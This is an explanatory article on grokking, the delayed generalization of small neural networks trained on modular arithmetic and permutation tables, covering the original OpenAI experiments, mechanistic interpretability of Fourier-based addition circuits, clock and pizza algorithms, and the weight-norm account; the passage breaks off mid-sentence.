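# Grokking: why neural networks sometimes generalize long after they have memorized

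## What grokking is and how it was found

Grokking occurs when a neural network fits its training examples early, performs poorly on new examples for a long time, and then, after more training on the same examples, performs well on new ones too. Researchers at OpenAI discovered it by accident while training small networks to do arithmetic. Most later work builds on *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022).

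Grokking does not fit the usual account of learning, in which a network normally improves on new examples as training lowers its error on the training examples. In a run that groks, the training error is already close to zero when the improvement on new examples begins, so something else must explain that improvement. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) centres on this question. It covers 45 articles, selected from 241 that cite the OpenAI paper and have "grokking" in the title or abstract.

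### Training, loss and weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts them using a set of examples with known answers, the training data. Researchers hold other examples back from training as test data (called "validation data" in the OpenAI paper) to check whether the network has learned the rule behind the examples or only the examples themselves. Good performance on test data is called generalization. A network that does well on the training data but badly on the test data has overfitted, or memorized, and engineers usually stop training around that point.

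In the tasks that matter here the network chooses one answer from a fixed list. For each possible answer $c$ it computes a raw score, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

The cross-entropy loss on one example is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. The goal of training is to reduce the average loss. With 97 possible answers, a network that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of $\ln 97$, about 4.57. The loss is about 0.11 if the network assigns the correct answer a probability of 90%, and 13.8 if it assigns a probability of one in a million.

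Accuracy is a cruder measure, the share of examples on which the correct answer has the highest logit. Test loss can rise while test accuracy stays flat, because the network becomes more confident in its wrong answers. Training loss can also keep falling long after training accuracy reaches 100%, because larger logits push the correct answers' probabilities closer to 1.

Gradient descent is the standard way to lower the loss. At each step, the training program computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Most programs compute each gradient on a random batch of examples, and a full pass through the training data is called an epoch. Adam, a popular variant, keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and divides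 it by a running estimate of their typical size. This lets a weight with tiny gradients still move at a fair pace, which matters once the training loss is nearly zero.

The weight norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures how large the weights are overall. Weight decay keeps it down by shrinking all weights slightly at every step. AdamW is Adam with this shrinking done as a separate operation. At a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, the usual implementation multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, so a weight that nothing else changed would lose about 63% of its size in 1,000 steps.

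The OpenAI networks were transformers, the design that large language models use at far greater scale. A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, each a word, symbol or number from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a learned list of numbers for each token in an embedding table. These lists pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention lets each position in the sequence take in information from earlier positions, in proportions that depend on the tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain small network, then processes each position separately. Finally, an output matrix converts the result into logits.

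### The delay and how to measure it

Grokking is a long delay, within one training run, between when a network performs well on its training data and when it performs well on unseen data. The grokking delay is the number of training steps between the two. Bertolotti and Cazzola divide such a run into a memorization phase, a plateau and a generalization phase.

Amir (2026), in *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization*, defines grokking using two times. The first, $t_{\text{mem}}(\varepsilon)$, is the earliest moment at which the training loss is at or below a small number $\varepsilon$. The second, $t_{\text{grok}}(\varepsilon,\delta)$, is the earliest moment after that at which test accuracy is at least $1-\delta$. A run groks if $t_{\text{grok}}$ is finite and "substantially larger" than $t_{\text{mem}}$. The definition doesn't refer to a cause, which is useful because researchers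 have proposed several competing ones. It also doesn't quantify "substantially", and researchers still disagree about which delays count as grokking.

The experimenter also chooses the thresholds. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), for instance, counts the epochs between 99% training accuracy and 98% validation accuracy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that moving a threshold from 95% to 99% can change the reported delay. If test accuracy rises quickly to 95% and then slowly towards 100%, the two settings give very different delays, so comparing figures from different papers requires checking their thresholds first.

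### An experiment left running

Two published accounts of the discovery agree that it was an accident but differ in the details. According to MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024), Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards wanted to find out how many example sums a model needed before it could add any two numbers. The models memorized the examples but failed on new sums. The pair then accidentally left some experiments running for days instead of hours, and found when they returned that the models could add.

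Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024) reports the version of the discovery that Alethea Power, who led the team, told at a conference in September 2022. "We got lucky," she said, "and by lucky, I mean forgetful." According to Power, one team member went on vacation without stopping a training run, and automatic tests alerted the others to the network's accuracy on unseen data.

The work was public before the January 2022 paper that people usually cite. The MATH-AI workshop at the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations listed it among its *Accepted Papers*. Rute (2021) announced the workshop on 6 May 2021, the day before it took place, in *Math-AI@ICLR*, a discussion thread among people who work on automated theorem proving. Daniel Selsam posted the paper's main plot there with the comment "Wild", and a few hours later Rute wondered how the result related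 to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again. How the two are related is still open to argument.

*Grokking*, the workshop version by Power, Burda and colleagues (2021), already used the name. "Grok" is a verb from Robert A. Heinlein's science-fiction novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*, which UW-Madison Data Science (2024) dates to 1961. In the novel, it means to understand something so thoroughly that it becomes part of oneself. In machine learning, the word describes the shape of two curves and does not imply understanding.

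### Tables of meaningless symbols

Power and colleagues built their datasets from binary operations, rules that take two elements and return a third. Nine of the rules used arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers run from 0 to 96 and then wrap round to 0, like hours on a clock, so 60 + 50 gives 13. These rules included addition, subtraction, division and polynomials such as $x^2+y^2$ and $x^3+xy$. Division modulo 97 has whole-number answers. The result of $x/y$ is the number that gives $x$ when multiplied by $y$, so 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 = 98, which wraps round to 1.

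Three more rules used the permutation group S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Its basic operation is composition, which means doing one rearrangement and then another. Unlike in addition, changing the order generally changes the result.

Every such rule fills a table. Addition modulo 97 has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries, division has 9,312 because dividing by zero is undefined, and composition in S5 has 14,400. For each run, the team trained the network on a random subset of the entries and tested it on the rest. The network has to fill in the missing entries, which Power and colleagues compare to solving a Sudoku.

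The task is harder than it sounds because each element was a separate token with no internal structure. The network received no digits, no ordering of the numbers and no description of what any permutation does to five objects. Each equation consisted of five tokens: $x$, a symbol for the operation, $y$, an equals sign and the answer. The loss was computed on the answer alone. The network could learn about the number 13 only from equations containing its token.

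The network was a transformer with two layers, a width of 128 (the length of the list of numbers at each position), four attention heads per layer and about 400,000 parameters outside the embeddings. When trained on half of the division table, it had around 86 parameters per training equation, more than enough to store every answer separately.

### The division run

The best-known result comes from division modulo 97 with half of the table in the training set. Training accuracy was close to perfect before step 1,000. Test accuracy barely rose above chance level, about 1%, until around step 100,000, and came close to perfect only near step one million. If the run used the standard batch size of 512 in these experiments, the network went through the same 4,656 equations about 110,000 times in a million steps.

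Test loss rose from roughly step 100 to step 100,000 before falling. For most of the run, an engineer watching the usual signals would have concluded that the network was overfitting and getting worse.

This run's settings were unusual for the paper. It used plain Adam with no weight decay, and the team says they extended it to a million steps to emphasize how late generalization can begin. Most of the other experiments used AdamW with a weight decay of 1, a learning rate of 0.001 and a limit of 100,000 steps. Under that limit, the division run would have ended about when test accuracy began to rise, and it would have looked like a failure to generalize. Grokking without weight decay became a problem for several later theories, and the explanation involves loss spikes and rounding errors.

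Not every run on these tables shows a long delay. Power and colleagues found that the delay was typical for all their operations when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network generalized within the step limit. With larger training sets, the training and test curves tended to rise together. With training sets below the minimum, the network did not generalize within any practical number of steps.

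### Less data, more steps

Within that band, small changes in the amount of data greatly change how long training takes. In most supervised learning, a smaller training set lowers the final score. Here the final score stayed at 100% over a range of training-set sizes, while the number of steps needed to reach it changed.

The team measured this most closely for composition in S5, with seven runs at each training set size and a limit of 500,000 steps. When the training set held between 25 and 30% of the table, each 1% less data added 40 to 50% to the median time before test accuracy reached 99%. If the 1% means one percentage point of the table, these increases compound so that the time roughly doubles with every two points removed. Cutting the training set from 30% to 25% of the table removes a sixth of the equations, from 4,320 down to 3,600, and multiplies the time by between $1.4^5$ (about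 5.4) and $1.5^5$ (about 7.6).

The time to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps, and if anything it fell as the training set shrank, as expected with less to memorize. The growing delay therefore comes almost entirely from test accuracy rising later. Power and colleagues saw a similar exponential pattern on every task their networks learned, and they describe it as trading computation for data.

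### What made generalization easier

The team also varied the training method on S5, keeping the limit at 100,000 steps, and recorded how much of the table the network needed to generalize. Weight decay had by far the largest effect, more than halving the data needed compared with most other interventions. Decay towards the weights' starting values rather than zero also helped, though less. Power and colleagues infer that small weights suit these tasks, but that this explains only part of the benefit. If it explained all of it, decay towards the random starting values should have helped much less than it did.

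Noise also helped, whether from small batches or from random numbers added to the weights or their updates. But some networks generalized with the exact gradient of the whole training set and no added noise, provided they trained on a high percentage of the table. The learning rate had to be within a range of about one order of magnitude.

All the methods reached 100% training accuracy within 1,000 to 10,000 steps. They differed only in their results on the test data, so no one could tell from the training curve which would generalize.

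In another experiment, the team replaced the answers in up to 3,000 training equations with answers from other equations. Every network still reached 100% training accuracy at some point, so it had memorized the false answers along with the true ones, and up to 1,000 false answers did little harm to generalization. The networks evidently had more than enough capacity to memorize the training data, so they didn't need to find the rule to fit it. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at the University of Maryland later found that after a simple network had grokked, it gave the correct answer even for training entries whose labels were wrong. The two findings are compatible because the OpenAI team claimed that training accuracy reached 100% at some point in the run, not that it stayed there.

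Power and colleagues tentatively suggested that the randomness of training may cause grokking by driving the weights towards flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely alter the loss. To test this, they trained many networks on S5 from different random starts, stopped when about half had high test accuracy, and measured how sharply the loss rose around each network's weights. Sharpness and test accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.80, so the networks that generalized tended to be in flatter regions. The correlation is strong, but it comes from a single dataset, and flatness could equally be a by-product of having found the rule.

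### Easy tables and impossible ones

Networks needed to see much more of the table to generalize on some operations than on others. Symmetric operations, where swapping $x$ and $y$ doesn't change the result, tended to require less of it than similar operations without this symmetry. The team thought this might be partly because a transformer can produce a symmetric function just by ignoring the order of the tokens.

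Subtraction and division took about the same amount of data, although division seems harder to people. The network receives only arbitrary symbols, so renaming the numbers doesn't change its task, and with the right renaming the division table is nearly the same as the subtraction table. For example, the powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, which include every number from 1 to 6. If each number is renamed by its exponent, 2 becomes "2", 4 becomes "4", and their product, 8, which equals 1 modulo 7, becomes "6". Multiplying the numbers is then the same as adding their new names. The same method works for any prime, if zero is left out, and it also turns division into subtraction.

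The networks also learned a less tidy hybrid rule that divides when $y$ is odd and subtracts when $y$ is even. On $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they memorized the training entries but did not generalize within the step limit, even with 95% of the table as training data. Power and colleagues remark that the data is effectively random to such a model.

Longer training might have helped the network generalize on those operations, as it had on division. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, tested them again with a one-layer transformer, weight decay and up to 300,000 steps. For $x^3+xy^2+y$, the best test accuracy was 18%, even with 90% of the table used for training. Other polynomials gave intermediate results. The network reached 74% on $x^2+xy+y^2$ with 70% of the table and learned it fully with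 80%, but on $x^2+xy+y^2+x$ it reached only 67% even with 90%. Furuta and colleagues checked whether the hard polynomials were hard because some answers came up much more often than others, but found no significant difference from the easy ones.

*Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) hypothesizes that standard training succeeds when the formula can be written as $h(g_1(x)+g_2(y))$, and fails otherwise. In this form, each input is transformed separately, the results are added, and the sum is transformed. Addition already has this form, $x^2+y^2$ has it because each input is squared separately, and multiplication has it after the relabelling by exponents. The formula $x^3+xy^2+y$ does not. The paper also describes a network whose weights are set by hand, which combines small parts that each multiply with another part that adds. This network can compute arbitrary modular polynomials, including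 those that training fails to learn, so neural networks can represent these solutions even though ordinary training doesn't find them.

The experiments support this dividing line only approximately, and nobody has proved it. Furuta and colleagues' transformer learned $x^3+xy$ modulo 97 from 90% of the table, although that formula lacks the required form, but it failed on the same formula modulo 59 and 113. Grokking can therefore depend on the prime as well as the rule.

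### A circle in the weights

Power and colleagues also examined the weights of networks that had generalized. The output matrix has one row of weights for each possible answer. They plotted these rows as points on a plane using t-SNE, a method that tries to keep similar rows close together. For modular addition, the points of some networks lay along a ring, and lines drawn from each number to the one 8 higher followed the ring in order. For S5, the permutations formed clusters, and each cluster was a coset, the set produced by composing one permutation with every member of a smaller group inside S5. The structure was clearer in networks trained with weight decay.

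The tokens started out as unrelated symbols, with no information about the order of the numbers, so the networks must have learned the circular arrangement from several thousand equations. This makes it hard to attribute the late jump in test accuracy to luck or a measurement quirk, since the weights of a network that had jumped showed traces of the mathematics behind its table. But the maps were made only from finished networks, so they could not show whether the circle formed suddenly at the jump or gradually during the long plateau. They also did not show what calculation the network performed. More than one procedure for adding can use numbers laid out on a circle, and the OpenAI paper did not identify which one its networks used.

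## How one transformer learned to add modulo 113

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how one small transformer that had grokked addition modulo 113 did the calculation. They used mechanistic interpretability, which means recovering a trained network's procedure from its weights and internal activity. They could then measure how much of the procedure the network contained at each point in training, including during the long plateau in test accuracy.

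Their transformer had one layer, a width of 128, four attention heads and 512 neurons in its MLP. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU. The network received $a$, $b$ and an equals sign, and had to produce $a + b$ modulo 113. The team trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, or about 3,830, using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Each of the 40,000 epochs was a single step on the whole training set. Training accuracy soon reached 100%. Test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

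### Addition as rotation

If the numbers from 0 to 112 are spaced evenly around a circle, they can be added modulo 113 by adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the start just as 113 returns to 0. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, consecutive numbers are $k/113$ of a turn apart, so the number $a$ has the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

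The embedding table supplies the coordinates of each number on each circle, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$. The attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates of $a$ and $b$ into those of their sum, using two identities from school trigonometry. If $\theta$ is the angle of $a$ and $\eta$ is the angle of $b$, then:

$$\cos(\theta+\eta) = \cos\theta\,\cos\eta - \sin\theta\,\sin\eta$$

$$\sin(\theta+\eta) = \cos\theta\,\sin\eta + \sin\theta\,\cos\eta$$

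These identities require multiplication. Attention can provide it because it multiplies each token's content by an attention weight that also depends on the tokens.

Finally, the output matrix compares the summed angle with the angle of every possible answer $c$ and adds up the results from all the circles:

$$z_c = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit for $c$, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight given to frequency $k$. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero, so every term peaks at the correct answer. At wrong answers, the terms partly cancel.

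The sum 3 + 5 modulo 7 is small enough to work through by hand. At frequency 1, each number is 51.4° further round the circle than the one before. The number 3 is at 154.3° and 5 is at 257.1°, so their sum is at 411.4°, which is 51.4° after a full turn. That is the position of 1, the correct answer. With every $\alpha_k$ set to 1, the seven possible answers score as follows:

| Frequencies used | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
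|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.40 | **2.00** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | **3.00** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

With one frequency, the correct answer scores only 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answers. Adding frequency 2 widens the lead to 1.60, and using all three frequencies widens it to 3.5. After the softmax, the probability of the correct answer is about 31% with one frequency and 85% with three.

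A single frequency does much worse modulo 113. At frequency 14, a step of 8 covers 112/113 of a turn, so an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so adding the two waves rules it out. An answer that is wrong by 16 still scores well at both frequencies, but a third frequency, 52, gives it a low score.

### Checking the weights

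Nanda and colleagues first looked for periodic patterns in the network. A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. For a list of 113 numbers, these waves have 56 distinct frequencies, and an arbitrary list generally requires all of them. The embedding table had substantial weight at only six, and the rest of the network made significant use of five of those, which the team called the key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The attention patterns, the neurons' activity and the logits all rose and fell periodically as $a$ and $b$ changed.

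The matrix that turns the neurons' activity into logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five key frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm. Along each direction, the corresponding function, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ or $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, explained 93 to 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each key frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the about 1.44 million logits across all pairs and answers.

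The team then examined individual neurons. For 433 of the 512, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency, and products of pairs of them, explained more than 85% of the variance in the neuron's activity.

A network that doesn't rely on the waves could also produce matches like these, so the fourth test was ablation, which means removing or replacing part of a network and measuring the effect. Assigning equal probability to all 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

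| Change to the finished network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activity with the fitted formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions from the neurons' activity | 5.27 |

Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm. These ablations are the strongest of the four lines of evidence. The network does worse than chance without the waves and slightly better than the full network with only the waves, which suggests that the rest is noise.

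### Two losses that reveal hidden progress

The team used the ablations to define two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in performance and are causally linked to it. Both can be computed from any saved copy of the network.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in $a+b$ at the key frequencies. The generalizing circuit is the part of the network that carries out the rule. Restricted loss falls as this circuit improves, even if other parts of the network have a larger effect on the logits.

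To calculate excluded loss, the team did the opposite, deleting only the five key frequencies and measuring the loss on the training data. A memorized table of answers should be spread over many frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect it, but a network that relies on the rule should start getting training examples wrong. A rise in excluded loss therefore shows that the network is coming to depend on the rule for examples it had already memorized.

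The two measures divide the run into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Falls suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network builds most of the generalizing circuit in the middle phase, while training and test loss both stay nearly flat. Training loss doesn't change because the memorizing and generalizing circuits both give the right answers on training pairs, so one can replace the other without affecting it. The sum of the squared weights falls slowly during this phase and sharply during cleanup. This suggests that weight decay drives both phases, since the generalizing circuit solves the task with smaller weights than the memorizing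 one.

On an unseen pair, the generalizing circuit raises the logit of the correct answer, while the memorizing circuit, which has no stored answer for that pair, adds more or less arbitrary amounts to all 113 logits. Suppose the generalizing circuit puts the correct answer 6 ahead, but the memorizing circuit adds 10 to a wrong one. The network then gets the pair wrong, so accuracy doesn't reflect the generalizing circuit's contribution. If weight decay shrinks that 10 to 5, the network gets the pair right. Many pairs change from wrong to right within a fairly short period, so test accuracy jumps during cleanup, although the generalizing circuit has been growing for thousands of epochs.

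Nanda and colleagues measured the network's accuracy with only the five key frequencies left in. This accuracy rose before ordinary test accuracy did, so the network already contained a working rule that the other frequencies were obscuring.

Both measures as defined use the key frequencies of the finished network, so they explain the jump after the fact but don't predict when it will come. The team mentions that one could avoid needing those frequencies by computing excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and taking the largest. This still requires knowing that the solution consists of waves.

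Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Progress Measures* that weight decay alone does not explain the final jump. In their analysis, weight decay only spreads the embeddings out evenly, and the choice of training pairs then limits test accuracy. To answer a test pair correctly, the model needs a training pair with the same answer close to it in the addition table, so a badly chosen training set can keep accuracy below 100% however long training lasts. They also propose a simpler progress measure, the average distance between the embeddings of consecutive numbers.

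The point about training pairs is plausible, but the reliance on consecutive numbers is hard to reconcile with the symmetry of the task. Renaming each number as 14 times itself modulo 113 keeps all the sums correct and makes no difference to the network, but it moves neighbours 14 places apart. At frequency 52, consecutive numbers lie 166° apart, almost on opposite sides of the circle.

### Other runs of the same experiment

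Four more networks with different random starting weights also learned the algorithm, each using a different set of three or four key frequencies. All five networks finished memorizing by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

The team also varied the number of layers, the prime and the share of all pairs used for training. Every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the algorithm. In 20 of the 21 such networks they list, the sum of cosines explained between 84 and 99% of the variance in the logits. In the other, which used only two frequencies, it explained 64%.

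When the training set contained 60% or more of the pairs, the networks learned the same algorithm but generalized immediately. The algorithm alone therefore doesn't explain the delay in grokking, which also requires a training set small enough that the networks memorize it before they generalize.

### Writing the weights down by hand

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, found a formula for the weights of an even simpler network that adds. It has two layers and no attention, and each of its neurons squares its input. Neuron $k$ receives one wave for each of the two numbers $n$ and $m$:

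$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}n+\varphi_k^{(1)}\right)+\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}m+\varphi_k^{(2)}\right)$$

The phases $\varphi$ shift the waves sideways. Squaring a sum, as in $(x+y)^2=x^2+2xy+y^2$, produces the product $xy$, so squaring provides the multiplication that attention provides in the transformer. A trigonometric identity turns that product into a wave in $n+m$ and a wave in $n-m$. The output layer then multiplies the result by another wave, $\cos(\frac{2\pi k}{p}q+\varphi_k^{(3)})$, for each possible answer $q$. One of the resulting terms is

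$$\cos\left(\tfrac{2\pi k}{p}(n+m-q)+\varphi_k^{(1)}+\varphi_k^{(2)}-\varphi_k^{(3)}\right)$$

If the phases satisfy $\varphi_k^{(1)}+\varphi_k^{(2)}=\varphi_k^{(3)}$, they drop out of this term, and the contributions of all the neurons add up at $q=n+m$. The unwanted terms keep their phases, so if the phases are otherwise random, these terms largely cancel when summed over the neurons. The solution is approximate because the cancellation is never perfect, but the cancellation improves as the network gets wider, and a wide enough network reaches 100% accuracy.

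Gromov then trained such networks from random weights. After grokking, their weights were periodic, with phases that nearly satisfied the condition. His networks grokked under plain gradient descent without weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' transformers needed weight decay or dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. The trigonometric solution therefore doesn't depend on a particular architecture or on weight decay. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* extends Gromov's formula to multiplication and to sums of many terms, and networks trained on these tasks also end up with weights similar to those the formulas give.

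Researchers have since found versions of the scheme in other settings. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating model that groks addition with pictures instead of symbols and combines periodic features using the same identities.

### Why training finds waves

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why training arrives at this formula, using two-layer networks, mainly with 512 neurons and addition modulo 23. Each neuron begins with a random mixture of all frequencies. They prove, for a simplified version of the training, that the frequency that starts out strongest and with its phases closest to alignment grows exponentially faster than the others until it is the only one left in the neuron. This would explain why different random starts lead to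 different key frequencies in the transformer.

A single neuron gives a noisy, biased signal. He and colleagues show that neurons sharing a frequency spread their phases evenly around the circle, so their errors cancel and the correct answer scores highest, much as in a majority vote. Most of their experiments could not show grokking because they trained on every possible pair, leaving none for testing. In separate runs with a test set, memorization was followed by two stages of generalization, in which weight decay removes leftover noise and refines the waves. This broadly matches the transformer's three phases.

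Theories that describe the weights as waves from the start don't explain why waves are the right description. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead starts from the training data and tries to use the largest terms in the gradient to derive how training selects frequencies.

Another result suggests that networks can contain the rule even if they never generalize. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examines ReLU networks trained on addition with so many false labels that their accuracy is 0.40%. Their input weights resemble square waves, which switch between two values, but the main phases still largely satisfy Gromov's condition. Idealized networks built from those phases reach 95.8% accuracy. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there, which agrees with the transformer's early rise in restricted accuracy. However, building an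 idealized network from clean waves supplies part of the algorithm, so 95.8% probably overstates how much the noisy network had learned.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed that networks with circular embeddings can add in more than one way. They called the transformer's algorithm the clock and trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some, they fixed the attention to always weight both numbers equally. These networks could not use attention to multiply, but they still learned to add.

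Zhong and colleagues named this network's method the pizza. The network averages the positions of the two numbers to get their midpoint. In the modulo 7 example, 3 and 5 are at 154.3° and 257.1°, so their midpoint lies in the direction 205.7°. Doubling that angle gives 411.4°, which is the same direction as 51.4°, the position of the correct answer, 1. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so each answer corresponds to a pair of opposite slices of the circle.

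The midpoint also has a length, and this affects the logit:

$$z_c = \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The first factor is 1 for 4 + 4, 0.62 for 3 + 5 and only 0.22 for 2 + 6, although all three sums equal 1 modulo 7. Numbers on nearly opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint close to the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Networks compensate by using several circles. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy was 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, and a clock network's was 100%.

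For each isolated circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the fixed-attention network's logits, and the clock formula explained about 75%. The team then varied attention gradually between fixed and normal. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention became stronger, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths.

Many networks fitted neither description. Among the one-layer transformers that reached 100% validation accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings, and among those with two to four layers, the share was 6 to 12%. The test for circularity was strict, so some of the others may have used waves too. But the team also found embeddings arranged along lines and more complicated curves, which they did not explain. These figures are the main reason not to assume that every network that adds correctly uses this transformer's algorithm.

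Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. They downloaded trained networks of both kinds published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons by frequency and examined the inputs to each group. In both kinds of network, the inputs formed the filled disc expected of a pizza. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave the same result, and the team concludes that the clock as originally described doesn't occur in practice. They trained the new networks on 90% of the pairs, a setting for ordinary learning rather than grokking, but that matters little when comparing finished algorithms.

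The correction also changes part of the account of the original transformer. Nanda and colleagues described its neurons using products of waves in $a$ and $b$. According to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, the input to a first-layer neuron is a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$, so the products must come from the neuron's nonlinearity, as they do in Gromov's network. The three phases don't depend on this detail, because restricted and excluded loss are computed from the logits.

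*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) goes further and describes clocks and pizzas as approximate versions of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem guarantees, for example, that a number below 15 can be identified from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. Each frequency in a network similarly narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, which are about 3.93 apart at frequency 15 modulo 59. Only the correct answer is a candidate at every frequency. On this view, much of the disagreement is about how much detail to use when describing an algorithm. Zhong and colleagues did find that the logits depend more strongly on $a-b$ in pizza networks than in clock networks, but both kinds of network use circles and a final comparison with each possible answer.

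### From rotations to permutations

Addition modulo a prime is a group operation, and so is the composition of permutations in S5. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the transformer's algorithm extends to all groups. A rotation can be written as a matrix, a small table of numbers, and multiplying two rotation matrices adds their angles. Similarly, every finite group has representations, which assign a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the elements. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them and scores each answer $c$ by how well its matrix fits the product. The cosine scores for addition are a special case.

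In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion after examining networks that had grokked permutations. They found neurons that sort permutations into cosets, the same sets that Power and colleagues had seen as clusters in their networks' output weights. For example, the 120 permutations in S5 fall into five cosets of 24 according to where they send the first object. If one permutation sends that object to the third place, and the next sends whatever is in the third place to the fifth, their composition sends the object to the fifth place. Enough partial facts of this kind identify the whole permutation without multiplying matrices.

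The two accounts are hard to tell apart from neuron activity alone. The activity of a neuron that responds only to where the first object goes can be written exactly in terms of a constant and one four-dimensional representation of S5, so a researcher looking for representations would find a clear match in a neuron that sorts by cosets. Evidence for either account has to come from how the neurons' outputs combine, and from ablations that affect only one of the proposed mechanisms. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) work towards a single account of both sets of results in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*.

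## Large initial weights: grokking on images, text and molecules

The weight norm of Nanda and colleagues' transformer fell as the network generalized, which suggested that weight decay was driving the change. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) proposed a general explanation of the delay based on the weight norm. If they are right, a network should grok on many tasks besides arithmetic when it starts with weights that are too large and has little training data. They tested this on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules.

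### An L and a U

Liu and colleagues treat a network's weights as an arrow with a length, the weight norm $w$, and a direction. For each length, they look for the direction with the lowest training loss:

$$\mathbf{w}^*(w)=\underset{\|\mathbf{w}\|=w}{\arg\min}\;L_{\text{train}}(\mathbf{w})$$

The reduced training and test losses at norm $w$ are the training and test losses of the weights $\mathbf{w}^*(w)$. To find these weights, the team trains a network as usual but rescales its weights to norm $w$ after every step.

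The reduced training loss looks like an L when plotted against the weight norm. The loss is high below some norm $w_c$, where the network cannot fit the training data, and stays near zero above it, where many weight directions fit the data. The loss should not rise again at larger norms, because a network can always have extra weight that does not affect its output.

The reduced test loss is U-shaped as a function of the weight norm. It is high at small norms because the network cannot fit the data, and lowest around $w_c$, in a range called the Goldilocks zone. It rises again at large norms because many of the functions that fit the training examples are wrong on other inputs. Liu and colleagues describe the U shape as common in experiments but do not claim to prove it for every task.

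The delay arises to the right of $w_c$, where training loss is flat but test loss is not. A network that starts there, at norm $w_0$, soon finds nearby weights that fit the training data. The gradient then almost vanishes, and weight decay is nearly the only thing still moving the weights. With learning rate $\eta$ and weight decay $\gamma$, each step multiplies the norm by $1-\eta\gamma$, so after $t$ steps it is about $w_0e^{-\eta\gamma t}$. It reaches $w_c$ when

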